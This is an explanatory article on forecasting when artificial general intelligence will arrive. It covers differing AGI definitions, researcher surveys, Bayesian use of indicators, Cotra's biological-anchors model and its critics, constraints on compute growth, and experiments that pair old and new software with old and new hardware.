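# Indicators for estimating time to AGI, and the use of counterfactual comparisons in timeline forecasts

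## What AGI forecasts predict, and how indicators and counterfactuals inform them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. Researchers call a forecast of its arrival a timeline, and most timelines are probability distributions over years. The median is the year at which the probability reaches 50%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) pooled the predictions that AI researchers made in 2023. The "pooled" forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

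Forecasters estimate the time left until AGI using indicators. An indicator is something observable today whose value should change that estimate, such as the amount of computation used to train new systems or their scores on tests. Many forecasts also rely on counterfactual comparisons between what happened and what would have happened if one factor had been different. Neither is much use until it is clear what is being forecast.

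### What counts as AGI

Forecasters' definitions of AGI differ in details that are easy to overlook, such as whether physical work counts, which human the machine has to outperform, and how much it may cost to run.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, speaks in its founding charter of "most economically valuable work". Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, adopt nearly the same wording, and concede that it leaves open which tasks qualify and how much is "most". (Language models drafted most of that review and people then checked and revised it. It is a good map of the field, but some of its details need checking against the works it cites.)

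Surveys usually ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but they have defined it in two quite different ways. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), it meant a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Grace and colleagues required machines to do "every task", and to do it "better and more cheaply than human workers". A system that wrote excellent legal briefs but could not rewire a house might meet the first definition but would fail the second. The two are easy to confuse, and Sarma and colleagues at one point put Müller and Bostrom's wording next to Grace and colleagues' dates.

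Sources also differ on what a much-quoted median forecast of 2030 refers to. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says the forecasters were predicting when AI would be better than humans at every cognitive task. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes what looks like the same group, but defines the milestone as every task, seemingly including robotics. The forecast is much bolder if it includes physical work such as plumbing.

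*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute's report on a survey of April and May 2026, gives the most carefully specified definition of AGI. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. The institute asked when most of its panel would agree that such a system exists. The experts' median was 2050, conditional on the panel agreeing before 2100, and the median expert gave only an 80% chance of that. If those answers are treated as one person's beliefs, which is only roughly right, the unconditional probability of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Interpolating linearly between 2050 and the panel's conditional 75% year of 2065 puts the unconditional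 median in the late 2050s.

Transformative AI is a different kind of target because it is defined by its consequences. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, introduced the term in 2016 for AI that brings a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Modellers often use a measurable version, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth.

Forecasts can differ by decades depending on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues also asked about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2116, compared with 2047 for every task. The gap is odd because an occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains it. The occupations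 question followed a series about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made people more cautious. The tasks question also told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the occupations question did not. The gap persists in the next round of the survey, which has answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations in that round.

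### Capability, deployment and effects on society

Grace and colleagues suspected another cause for the gap. Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", but some people may have read the occupations question as asking when machines would actually take over the jobs. Sarma and colleagues make this mistake when they write that the occupations estimate requires economic deployment as well as capability.

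Their own framework helps prevent it. They distinguish three dates: when a system with some capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when it is deployed in widely used products and workflows; and when it begins to have measurable effects on productivity, jobs or national security. Computer scientists mostly forecast when a capability will exist, while economists mostly forecast its effects. So a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major labour impact until 2045 could both be right.

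The gap between the stages can be large. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at the AI company Anthropic, estimated that language models could in theory assist with 94% of the tasks in computer and mathematics occupations, while their measure of actual workplace use covered 33%, according to NDTV's *All Humans Will Become Unemployable*. Assisting with a task is a much weaker standard than doing it, so the 94% doesn't measure how close AI is to AGI. Factories took decades to turn electric power into broad productivity gains, but that lag is a weak guide to how long AI will take, because software spreads far faster than electric motors did and capable AI might help to deploy itself.

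Society could also change a great deal before AGI exists. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models an extreme scenario in which AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Economic growth then rises to 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The AI in this scenario is still well short of AGI, which would do nearly all cognitive work.

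Separating the stages helps to locate a disagreement. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed US adults and the staff of Anthropic, where the research was done. Over half of the staff think AI could handle at least 80% of their current work by 2030, but only 5% of US workers think the same of their own jobs. In both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own job also expect higher unemployment, and the link is about equally strong. On this measure, the groups disagree about how fast capability will grow, but hardly at all about how it would affect employment.

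### Indicators: inputs, outputs and effects

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes indicators as variables with enough data to extrapolate a trend relevant to what is being forecast. Its best example is chess. In 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the Elo rating, a standard measure of playing strength, of the best chess programs since 1965. They extended the line and correctly predicted that a machine would overtake the world champion in 1997. Elo put the programs and the champion on one agreed scale. AGI has no such scale, so forecasters have to combine less direct evidence.

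Some of that evidence concerns inputs to AI development, such as computing capacity, money and researchers. Inputs are comparatively easy to count and change early, but the same input can produce very different amounts of capability. Test scores and other outputs are closer to what forecasters are trying to predict, but a system can do well on a test and badly at the work the test is meant to represent. Other evidence concerns effects, such as how many people use AI, what they pay for it and what happens to jobs. Effects show that a capability has value outside the laboratory, but they appear last and depend on laws, habits and prices as well as on what the systems can do.

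Compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system, is the input that forecasters discuss most. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps on numbers such as 3.14. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would perform a total of about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a training run of 100 days at full speed.

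If a new training method reaches the same performance as an old one with a tenth of the compute, its compute-equivalent gain is 10. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP with the new method then matches a run of 10²⁶ FLOP with the old one, so its effective compute is 10²⁶ FLOP. Researchers in this field usually express growth rates as doubling times, the time a steadily growing quantity takes to double. A quantity that grows fourfold every year has a doubling time of six months.

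### How much an observation should move a forecast

The answer depends on how much more probable the observation is if AGI is near than if it is far. Take an illustrative case, with invented numbers. A forecaster divides the possibilities into "near" (AGI within ten years, say) and "far", and starts at odds of 1 to 3 that it is near, which is a probability of 25%. AI systems then pass some demanding test. She thinks that the chance of seeing this by now was 0.6 if AGI is near and 0.2 if it is far. The ratio of the two, the likelihood ratio, is 3, and Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds by it:

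1/3 × 0.6/0.2 = 1/1

The odds are now even, and her probability has gone from 25% to 50%.

If the probability of passing the test had been 0.6 in either case, the ratio would have been 1 and the odds would have stayed at 1 to 3. The result might be impressive and make headlines, but it would be no evidence about the date. A chief executive's announcement that AGI is close probably has a ratio not far above 1, since executives have reasons to make such announcements in either case.

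A useful indicator must therefore also be able to lower the probability that AGI is near. In the example, the chance that systems would *not* have passed by now was 0.4 if AGI is near and 0.8 if it is far, so a failure would have halved the odds to 1 to 6, a probability of about 14%. Someone who would move to 50% after a pass but stay at 25% after a failure is making a mistake.

Forecasters rarely state their likelihood ratios, but these can sometimes be worked out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a pilot study of the chance that AI will soon progress as much in two years as it did between 2018 and 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters, who are skilled generalists, gave 8%. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% in scenarios where AI beats human researchers on month-long research projects. The rise must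 be from the superforecasters' 8%, since 18% is below the specialists' 20%. Their odds therefore rose from about 0.087 to about 0.22, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, modest for such a striking achievement. In other words, they implicitly treated success on month-long projects as about two and a half times as probable if AI progress is about to speed up this much as if it is not.

The probabilities used in these calculations are themselves judgements, and people who disagree about timelines will often disagree about those too. A second observation can be counted in full only if it is independent evidence. Rising investment in AI and rising compute largely reflect the same spending, so a forecaster who counts both in full will be overconfident.

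### Four uses of counterfactual comparisons

A trend continues only as long as its causes do, so forecasters need to know which causes have driven it. To find out, they have to ask what would have happened without a given cause.

Researchers can test the counterfactual most directly by running an old program on a new machine, or a new program on an old machine. This shows how much of the improvement comes from the program and how much from the machine.

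Nobody can rerun history with one factor changed, so estimates of what would have happened rest on judgement. Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers to imagine that only half as much of some input had been available over the past decade, and to estimate how much AI progress would have been lost. Respondents thought that halving the fall in the cost of computing would have reduced progress most, and that halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms would have reduced it least. The differences were fairly small, which counts against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant cause of AI progress. But suspiciously many people answered 0% or 100%, and Grace and colleagues think that some misunderstood the question.

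A third comparison is between present-day work done with AI and the same work done without it. The factor by which AI speeds people up is called uplift. Sacher and colleagues found that 26% of US adults who use AI at work say a task takes them a quarter of the time or less with AI, an uplift of at least four. Among Anthropic's staff, the share was 59%. Both figures rely on people's guesses about how long a task would have taken without AI. A trial that randomly assigns tasks to be done with or without AI measures how long similar tasks take without it.

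Finally, forecasters ask what would happen if a condition changed. Korinek and colleagues, for example, assume several paths for AI capability and calculate wages and unemployment along each. For timelines, the most important condition is probably slower growth in compute, and its cause matters. If companies cut spending because larger models were no longer worth the investment, the cut would be evidence for a later AGI date, beyond the delay from slower compute growth. An electricity shortage could slow compute growth just as much without providing that additional evidence.

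Suppose, again with invented numbers, that compute grows fourfold a year and better methods add a threefold compute-equivalent gain each year. Effective compute then grows twelvefold a year and doubles about every three and a half months. If compute stayed at its present level, effective compute would grow threefold a year and double about every seven and a half months. This assumes that methods would keep improving at the same rate without additional compute. But researchers need compute to test their ideas, and some methods are scale-dependent, meaning that their advantage grows with the amount of compute used. To the extent that either factor matters, growth would slow more than this calculation suggests.

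## Hardware: from computing capacity to a date

The oldest way to get from computing capacity to a date is to estimate how much computation the human brain does and ask when a computer that powerful will be affordable. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that strong AI would arrive in about 2010. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, also relied on hardware trends for his 1993 forecast. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he qualified it ten years later because people might have enough hardware for AI but not the software.

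### Matching the brain

Katja Grace, who later led the survey of AI researchers described above, collected the published analyses for the research project AI Impacts. She wrote in *How AI timelines are estimated* (2015) that about half of them extrapolated hardware trends. A typical author estimated how much computation the brain performs, extrapolated the falling price of hardware to find the year in which that much computation would be cheap, and added a guess for how long the software would take.

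Both the brain estimate and the price are shaky. Moravec worked out how much hardware would reproduce the image processing in parts of the retina, then multiplied by how much heavier the brain is. That only works if the retina is typical of the brain and computation goes with mass. As for "cheap", Grace points out that choosing $1,000 instead of $1 million moves the date by about fifteen years. (That is for prices that halve every eighteen months. If they halve every two and a half years, it's twenty-five.)

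Her deeper objection is that hardware and software can substitute for each other. The strong Go program MoGo, with enough hardware for 64 simulated games per move, played about as well as the weaker FatMan with enough for 1,024. FatMan's simulations probably took less computation each, so the difference in hardware was less than sixteenfold, but MoGo still needed less. AI could arrive well before computers match the brain's computing capacity if human programmers are better designers than evolution was, or well after if they are worse. In chess, machines beat people with far less computing capacity than a brain has.

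How much this matters depends on how much better software must be to make up for less hardware. If a small reduction in hardware requires much better software, then most plausible designs need roughly the same hardware, and the matching date is a decent guess. Grace knew of no strong evidence either way, and concluded that human-level AI was only moderately more likely around that date. Hardware may deserve more weight than her objection suggests. The blog Bayesian Investor (2017) notes that algorithms seem to have improved about as fast as hardware in several domains, and cites the economist Robin Hanson's explanation that better hardware causes the better algorithms.

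AGI did not arrive when companies became able to afford hardware that matched estimates of the brain's computing capacity. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 study estimated that the brain performs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, according to the forum post *Concerns with BioAnchors Timelines*, which adds that Nvidia's V100 chip performed 10¹⁴ and cost about $10,000. One chip therefore matched the low estimates, and a thousand would have matched the highest for $10 million, a price many companies could afford.

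### Cotra's biological anchors

A computer as powerful as a brain does nothing useful until someone has trained a system to run on it, and training a system takes far more compute than running it. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, therefore estimated how much compute it would take to train a single model that would be transformative once many copies of it were running. Open Philanthropy wanted to know when such transformative AI (TAI) might arrive.

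Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, based her forecast on a counterfactual estimate of how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI model using the methods of 2020, with a few years to adapt them. Nobody can run that experiment, so Cotra made several guesses, which she called anchors, based on the fact that some process produced brains using some amount of computation.

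The lifetime anchor is the easiest to follow. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, it performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 32 years, or roughly 10⁹ seconds. That was only about ten times the compute used for AlphaStar, a 2019 program that plays the video game StarCraft. Cotra multiplied the 10²⁴ figure by a thousand because AI systems learn much less efficiently than people. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, for example, was trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of reading.

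Her next correction works as a likelihood argument. AlphaStar's training cost only about $1 million. If a run of that size, or a few hundred times larger, could produce transformative AI, some company would probably have done it already. She therefore ruled out anything below the 10²³ FLOP used to train AlphaStar and discounted amounts from there up to 10²⁷, with smaller discounts for larger amounts. This raised the lifetime median to about 10²⁸ FLOP.

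The evolution anchor is the total computation performed by all the nervous systems that led to us. Cotra assumed the average ancestor was something like a nematode worm, performing 10⁴ FLOP per second, with 10²¹ of them alive at any time. Together they performed 10²⁵ FLOP per second for about 10¹⁶ seconds, or 10⁴¹ FLOP in total.

Cotra put most of her weight on three further anchors, which take only the brain's processing power from biology and estimate the training from how neural networks behave. The calculation has the form

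training compute = F × H × N

where F is the compute the model uses per "subjective second", the time it needs to take in as much data as a person takes in during one second. N is the number of data points it must learn from, and grows with the size of the model. H is the horizon length: how many subjective seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. For predicting the next word it is about one second. For learning to master a new profession it might be months or years.

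Cotra set F at about 10¹⁶, ten times her estimate for the brain. With a horizon of 32 seconds her median requirement is 10³¹ FLOP, which implies roughly 3 × 10¹³ data points:

10¹⁶ × 32 × (3 × 10¹³) ≈ 10³¹

A horizon a thousand times longer requires about a thousand times more computation. Cotra considered horizons from one second to several years plausible, and called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty.

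The remaining anchor keeps a long horizon but assumes that the model needs only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10⁸, which makes training far cheaper. Cotra was sceptical because the same reasoning implied that a model able to learn a new video game within minutes would have cost only a couple of million dollars to train in 2020, and nobody had trained one.

| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Cotra's weight |
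|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon (median 32 seconds) | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon (median 9 hours) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon (median 1 year) | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor implies | not estimated | 10% |

The anchors' medians span thirteen orders of magnitude, and the weights are, as Cotra says, largely intuition, but the middle of the combined distribution depends little on the extreme anchors. Adding up the weights in order of increasing compute gives 35% before the medium-horizon hypothesis and 65% after it, so the overall median falls inside that hypothesis. Someone who finds both the lifetime and evolution anchors absurd can remove them and get nearly the same median. The extreme anchors have more effect on the tails, where they account for a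 good part of the chance of very early or very late dates.

### From a requirement to a year

The rest of the model asks when someone could afford the run. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* sets out the three trends Cotra used:

- **Methods.** Better algorithms halve the compute required every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.
- **Prices.** The cost of a given amount of compute halves about every two and a half years, and levels off after a millionfold fall.
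- **Spending.** After a rapid increase up to 2025, the budget for the largest run doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Cotra took that ceiling from past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

Multiplied together, these make effective compute grow about 2.5-fold a year after 2025, so a tenfold increase takes roughly two and a half years.

The model puts the probability that affordable compute exceeds the requirement at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if every anchor was too low, which capped the probability at 90%. She rounded her median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

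The model estimates only when a project could afford the training run. Someone still has to decide to pay for it, find the data and make it work. The estimate also depends heavily on choices that Cotra herself thought reasonable people could make differently. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports that her probability for 2036 was 18% on her best guesses, 2% on conservative settings and 45% on aggressive ones.

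### The 2022 revision and the 2026 retrospective

According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Cotra brought her median forward to 2040 in August 2022, partly because she had overestimated the price of compute in 2020 by nearly a factor of ten. At the model's growth rate, a tenfold difference in price moves the date by only about two and a half years, so most of the change must have had other causes.

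The first reason she listed was a change in what she thought the model would need to do. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, including scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough for the model to automate most AI research, because the automated researchers could then develop the remaining capabilities. She also thought such a model could be trained on short horizons, which takes much less compute.

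Cotra's probability for 2036 rose from about 15%, slightly below the model's figure, to 35%. That is a likelihood ratio of about 3, which Cotra also calculated herself. Much of the increase came from her rethinking which capability matters, so not all of it is evidence from hardware.

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) revisits the forecast, relying on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared Cotra's model and a 2023 successor by Tom Davidson with data collected by Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and on the price of compute. They had left out the length of training runs, which companies extended. They also badly underestimated algorithmic progress, expecting algorithms to improve by 30% a year when they actually improved by about 200%, or threefold.

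Overall, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the expected 3.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the difference.

Cotra made this mistake despite having data. Her main source was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that by 2019 researchers needed 44 times less compute to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. The compute needed had halved about every 16 months, so efficiency had improved by about 70% a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate, arguing that researchers can optimise directly for a benchmark but not for a transformative model that nobody has built yet. The argument was sensible, but the adjustment made her estimate less accurate.

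Alexander's explanation is that AlexNet's task was easy and most of the gains on it had already been made, while methods at the frontier still had a lot of room to improve. The next section discusses whether gains from methods are the same at every scale, which is a question for experiments. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. A blogger known as Nostalgebraist noticed that warning early and complained that she had spent her time on the wrong things.

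Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, had guessed that algorithms would improve faster than this. He also objected that the model was overconfident because it treated price trends and algorithmic progress as single numbers rather than ranges. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, he reports that by December 2023 his own median was 2030 or earlier.

When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, it gave 2030. Alexander treats this as roughly the right answer and Cotra's 2050s as about twenty years too late. But AGI has not arrived, so he is comparing her forecast with other forecasts, and not all of them agree with him. The experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in 2026 gave a conditional median of 2050, though for a demanding definition of AGI. The data show that one input was wrong by a wide margin, but can't yet show that the requirement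 was right.

### A worked example

The arithmetic can be done by hand. Suppose that AGI would take 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 methods, which is close to the middle of Cotra's distribution. Suppose also that the largest training run of 2025 used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, that methods have improved threefold a year since 2020, and that compute grows fivefold a year.

Five years of better methods multiply the 2025 run by 3⁵, or 243, so it is worth about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020 terms. The requirement is about 82,000 times larger. Effective compute grows 3 × 5 = 15-fold a year, so the time needed to close the gap is

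ln(82,000) / ln(15) ≈ 4.2 years

which means 2029. Every further factor of ten in the requirement adds ln(10)/ln(15), or 0.85 years.

If the requirement were ten thousand times higher, at 10³⁸ FLOP, the date would be only about three and a half years later. Even the evolution anchor's 10⁴¹ FLOP would be within reach by about 2035. When growth is this fast, even very large disagreements about the brain hardly affect the date, which depends almost entirely on how fast the inputs grow and for how long.

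With Epoch AI's figure of 3.6-fold annual growth in compute instead of the assumed fivefold, the gap closes in just under five years. Also replacing the threefold improvement in methods with the 30% that Cotra expected, both since 2020 and from now on, lengthens this to ten years.

The same numbers can be used to test the anchors. The largest run of 2025 used 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020 terms, ten times the lifetime anchor's median, and did not produce a transformative model. Cotra gave less weight to amounts of compute that companies had already tried, and by the same logic the lifetime anchor has now lost more than half of its small original weight. Effective compute would reach the short-horizon median of 10³¹ FLOP about a year and a half after the 2025 run. If it reaches that level without producing transformative AI, the short-horizon anchor also becomes less credible, and the remaining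 probability shifts towards higher compute requirements.

### A forecast or an upper bound?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thought the whole approach was mistaken. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) stages imaginary conversations with forecasters, beginning with Moravec in 1988. He accepts that one can predict AGI will come eventually, because brains show that the problem is solvable, but he thinks its date is harder to predict. He says people foresaw nuclear weapons but not that they would arrive in 1945, and that forecasters rarely get such dates right until the technology is about two years away.

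In his view, we can learn very little from the amount of computation in a brain, or in evolution, about when engineers will build AGI, because they will not do it the way biology did. He expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant, and he thought these could not be predicted from a smooth curve of algorithmic progress, just as an engineer in 1900 could not have built an aeroplane by spending more on existing methods.

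This led him to a forecast of his own, or at least a direction. Either deep learning would succeed quickly, or it wouldn't, in which case people would have decades to find something better. Both routes end before the 2050s. He also pointed out that Cotra's median was about thirty years away, where, according to a joke known as Platt's law, forecasters always put strong AI. (Her revised median, eighteen years away when she gave it, breaks the pattern.)

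Holden Karnofsky, Cotra's colleague, answered that Yudkowsky had misread the model's purpose. According to Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, most of the critique attacks assumptions about how transformative AI will be developed that Cotra explicitly did not make. He states his position in the title of a second essay, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. If the brute-force route of training one gigantic model with known methods would work by some date, a cleverer route can only get there sooner, so that date is a rough upper limit whatever method is eventually used.

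This answers the aeroplane objection well, but it makes the forecast much less informative. If 2050 is a soft latest date, it doesn't show how much earlier AGI might come, and nobody should use it as a median. The bound is also not very firm, because it assumes that brute force works at some affordable scale, that compute keeps getting cheaper, and that no regulation or other obstacle gets in the way. Cotra thought the model overstated the chance of very early dates, because it left out such obstacles, and understated the chance of later ones, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then.

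Judging by current forecasts, Yudkowsky has so far been right that AGI would come sooner than Cotra estimated, but wrong that a new paradigm would be the reason. As of 2026, Alexander finds no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected. The nearest candidate is letting models use more compute while answering a question, a practice that took off in 2024, but Alexander doesn't think it qualifies. Forecasts became shorter mainly because deep learning improved faster than Cotra had assumed.

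Some later modellers have kept the structure of her model but dropped its comparisons with biology. The AI Futures Project, for instance, estimates the effective compute required for an automated coder from the length of coding tasks that AI can already complete. This replaces a guess about brains with a measurement of current systems, but it still requires extrapolating from those systems to an automated coder.

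### How long the inputs can keep growing

The worked example gave such early dates because its compute grew fivefold a year. Chips improve much more slowly. If the price of compute halves every two and a half years, a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much each year, and the rest of the growth has to come from bigger budgets or longer training runs. Runs can't keep getting longer for many years, because a company that trains one model for several years will release it after its competitors have moved on. So most of the growth has to come from spending, which would need to rise nearly fourfold a year.

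Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). This is more than twice the 1% of American GDP that Cotra allowed for a single training run, but it pays for everything those companies build. If it kept growing at 77% a year, it would exceed current American GDP, about $30 trillion, in less than seven years. Spending on the largest run can grow faster than total spending for a while, as companies put a larger share of their investment into it, but once that share is high, it can grow no faster than the total.

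Power is another limit. In Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking of AI data centres, xAI's Colossus 2 is first among those in operation, at about 946 megawatts. Suppose the largest run needed that much power today, and the work chips do per watt grew by 30% a year. If compute grew fivefold each year, the largest run would need about 200 gigawatts after four years, roughly two-fifths of average US electricity consumption. Developers can spread a run over several sites, but they would still have to build the power stations.

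The year in which growth will slow remains uncertain. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) estimates that compute scaling will probably start to slow in about four years. In the worked example, the gap closes at almost exactly that point, which makes a precise forecast difficult. If the estimated requirement is ten times too low, or growth slows two years early, the last part of the gap will take much longer to close.

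A stall would mean different things depending on where it happened. If chips stopped getting cheaper, growth would depend entirely on budgets, and companies would reach their spending limits sooner. A shortage of power or data-centre sites would only delay the largest runs. Falling investment could also be evidence for a later date, as explained earlier. In the worked example, if compute stopped growing and methods somehow kept improving threefold a year, the gap would take about ten years to close. If methods stopped improving and compute kept growing fivefold a year, it would take about seven.

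A slowdown also changes how a forecast spreads probability across years. In Cotra's model, each additional order of magnitude of effective compute has some chance of being enough for AGI, so the chance of AGI in a given year depends on how fast effective compute grows. Growth of fifteenfold a year adds about 1.2 orders of magnitude, while growth of 2.5-fold adds only 0.4. If AGI has not arrived when the spending boom ends, its probability per year should then fall, perhaps to about a third of what it was.

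## Experiments that pair old software with new machines and new software with old ones

A stall in compute would slow AI more if past progress came mostly from better hardware than if it came mostly from better software. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared the two by running old solvers on new machines and new solvers on old ones, with about twenty years between old and new.

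### The time leap challenge

SAT is short for satisfiability. A SAT problem is a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false, and the task is to find values that make the whole formula true or to show that there are none. Take the formula

(A or B) and (not A or B) and (not B or C)

It is true if B and C are both true, whatever A is. With three variables, a program can try all eight combinations. But each extra variable doubles the number of combinations, and a hundred variables allow about 10³⁰, so solvers need ways to avoid most of the search. Researchers have run competitions between SAT solvers for decades, so there is a long record of old programs and standard problems.

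Fichte and colleagues set up two teams. One had three old solvers, from 1996, 2001 and 2003, running on a 2019 computer. The other had three modern solvers, one from 2016 and two from 2019, running on a Pentium III from 1999. Every solver got the same 200 problems, with a limit of 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each. They also ran the two pairings that belong to neither team, so the results cover all four combinations:

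| Solver | Problems solved on the 1999 machine | Problems solved on the 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| *Average of old solvers* | *53* | *80* |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| *Average of modern solvers* | *94* | *191* |

The modern solvers on the old machine solved an average of 94 problems, compared with 80 for the old solvers on the modern machine. The best modern solver also beat the best old one, by 106 to 93. But both groups solved 124 problems if we count every problem that at least one solver in the group solved. Fichte and colleagues conclude that better algorithms have mattered at least as much as better hardware.

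Compared with the old solvers on the old machine, the old solvers on the new machine solved 27 more problems, and the new solvers on the old machine solved 41 more. The new solvers on the new machine solved 138 more, for a total of 191. Even if the two improvements had multiplied, the total would have been only about 142. The new solvers therefore gained more from the new hardware than the old ones did.

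That comparison should be treated with caution because the number of problems solved is a crude measure, and the choice of problems probably favoured new solvers on new hardware. The problems came from competitions held in 2009 and 2012, after the old solvers were written, and Fichte and colleagues had used Glucose on modern hardware to check that the set was suitably hard. Still, individual solvers differ in the same way. Grasp solved only three more problems on a machine twenty years newer. MapleSat19, which won a major competition in 2019, did worse on the Pentium III than siege did on the new machine. Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation for this but suspected that MapleSat19's developers had tuned it for modern hardware.

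They also ran solvers by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who wrote programs from several eras of SAT solving in a uniform style. His version of the older backtracking method solved six problems on the old machine and four on the new one. His version of the newer method, which records why each dead end failed so as not to repeat the mistake, went from 31 to 98. (The old method did benefit from the new machine once he added a step that simplifies the problem first, going from 4 to 45.)

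The experiment was an imperfect comparison. The source code of some old solvers no longer exists, so the makeup of the old team depended partly on which code had survived. Old operating systems and compilers would not run on new hardware, so both teams used modern ones, which may have helped the old solvers. Fichte and colleagues warn that other solvers or other problems might have given a different result.

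### Other swaps, from chess to handwriting

Katja Grace's 2013 review for MIRI, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, came to a similar conclusion from historical records. In fields including SAT solving, board games, physics simulation and optimisation, gains from algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. For chess and Go, according to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), she estimated how much a doubling of hardware improves play, calculated how much improvement Moore's law could account for, and credited the rest to software. If software made each doubling of hardware more valuable, this method can't show how much of the improvement to credit to each. Grace thought her estimates were optimistic because people notice and measure the problems on which progress is fast.

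Among such fields, Hernandez and Brown found the fastest progress in mixed-integer programming, which businesses use for scheduling and planning. Robert Bixby, who ran a company that sells the software, had timed 21 years of commercial releases on 1,892 problems while keeping the hardware fixed. The software doubled in speed every 13 months, or several hundred thousandfold over the 21 years, while hardware improved about 1,500-fold. Bixby had a commercial reason to show rapid progress, but his time limit of 30,000 seconds per attempt understated it by making the slowest old programs look faster than they were.

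In 1997 Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer, beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Michael Hippke, in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), estimated that Stockfish, a modern chess program, would have played at that level on an ordinary PC from 1994. He measured how Stockfish's playing strength falls as it gets less computation, and matched the result to the speed of older machines. He estimated that modern programs need about a hundredth of the computation that older ones need to play equally well. Because he partly simulated running a modern program on an old machine, his estimate assumes that Stockfish would have fitted on the 1994 PC and run properly.

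Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, did something similar for neural networks in *Deep Neural Nets: 33 years ago and 33 years from now* (2022). He rebuilt a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits. Training took about 90 seconds on his laptop, around 3,000 times faster than the original three days on a workstation. The faster machine did not by itself make the network much more accurate. His copy misread about 4% of the test digits, compared with 5% for the original.

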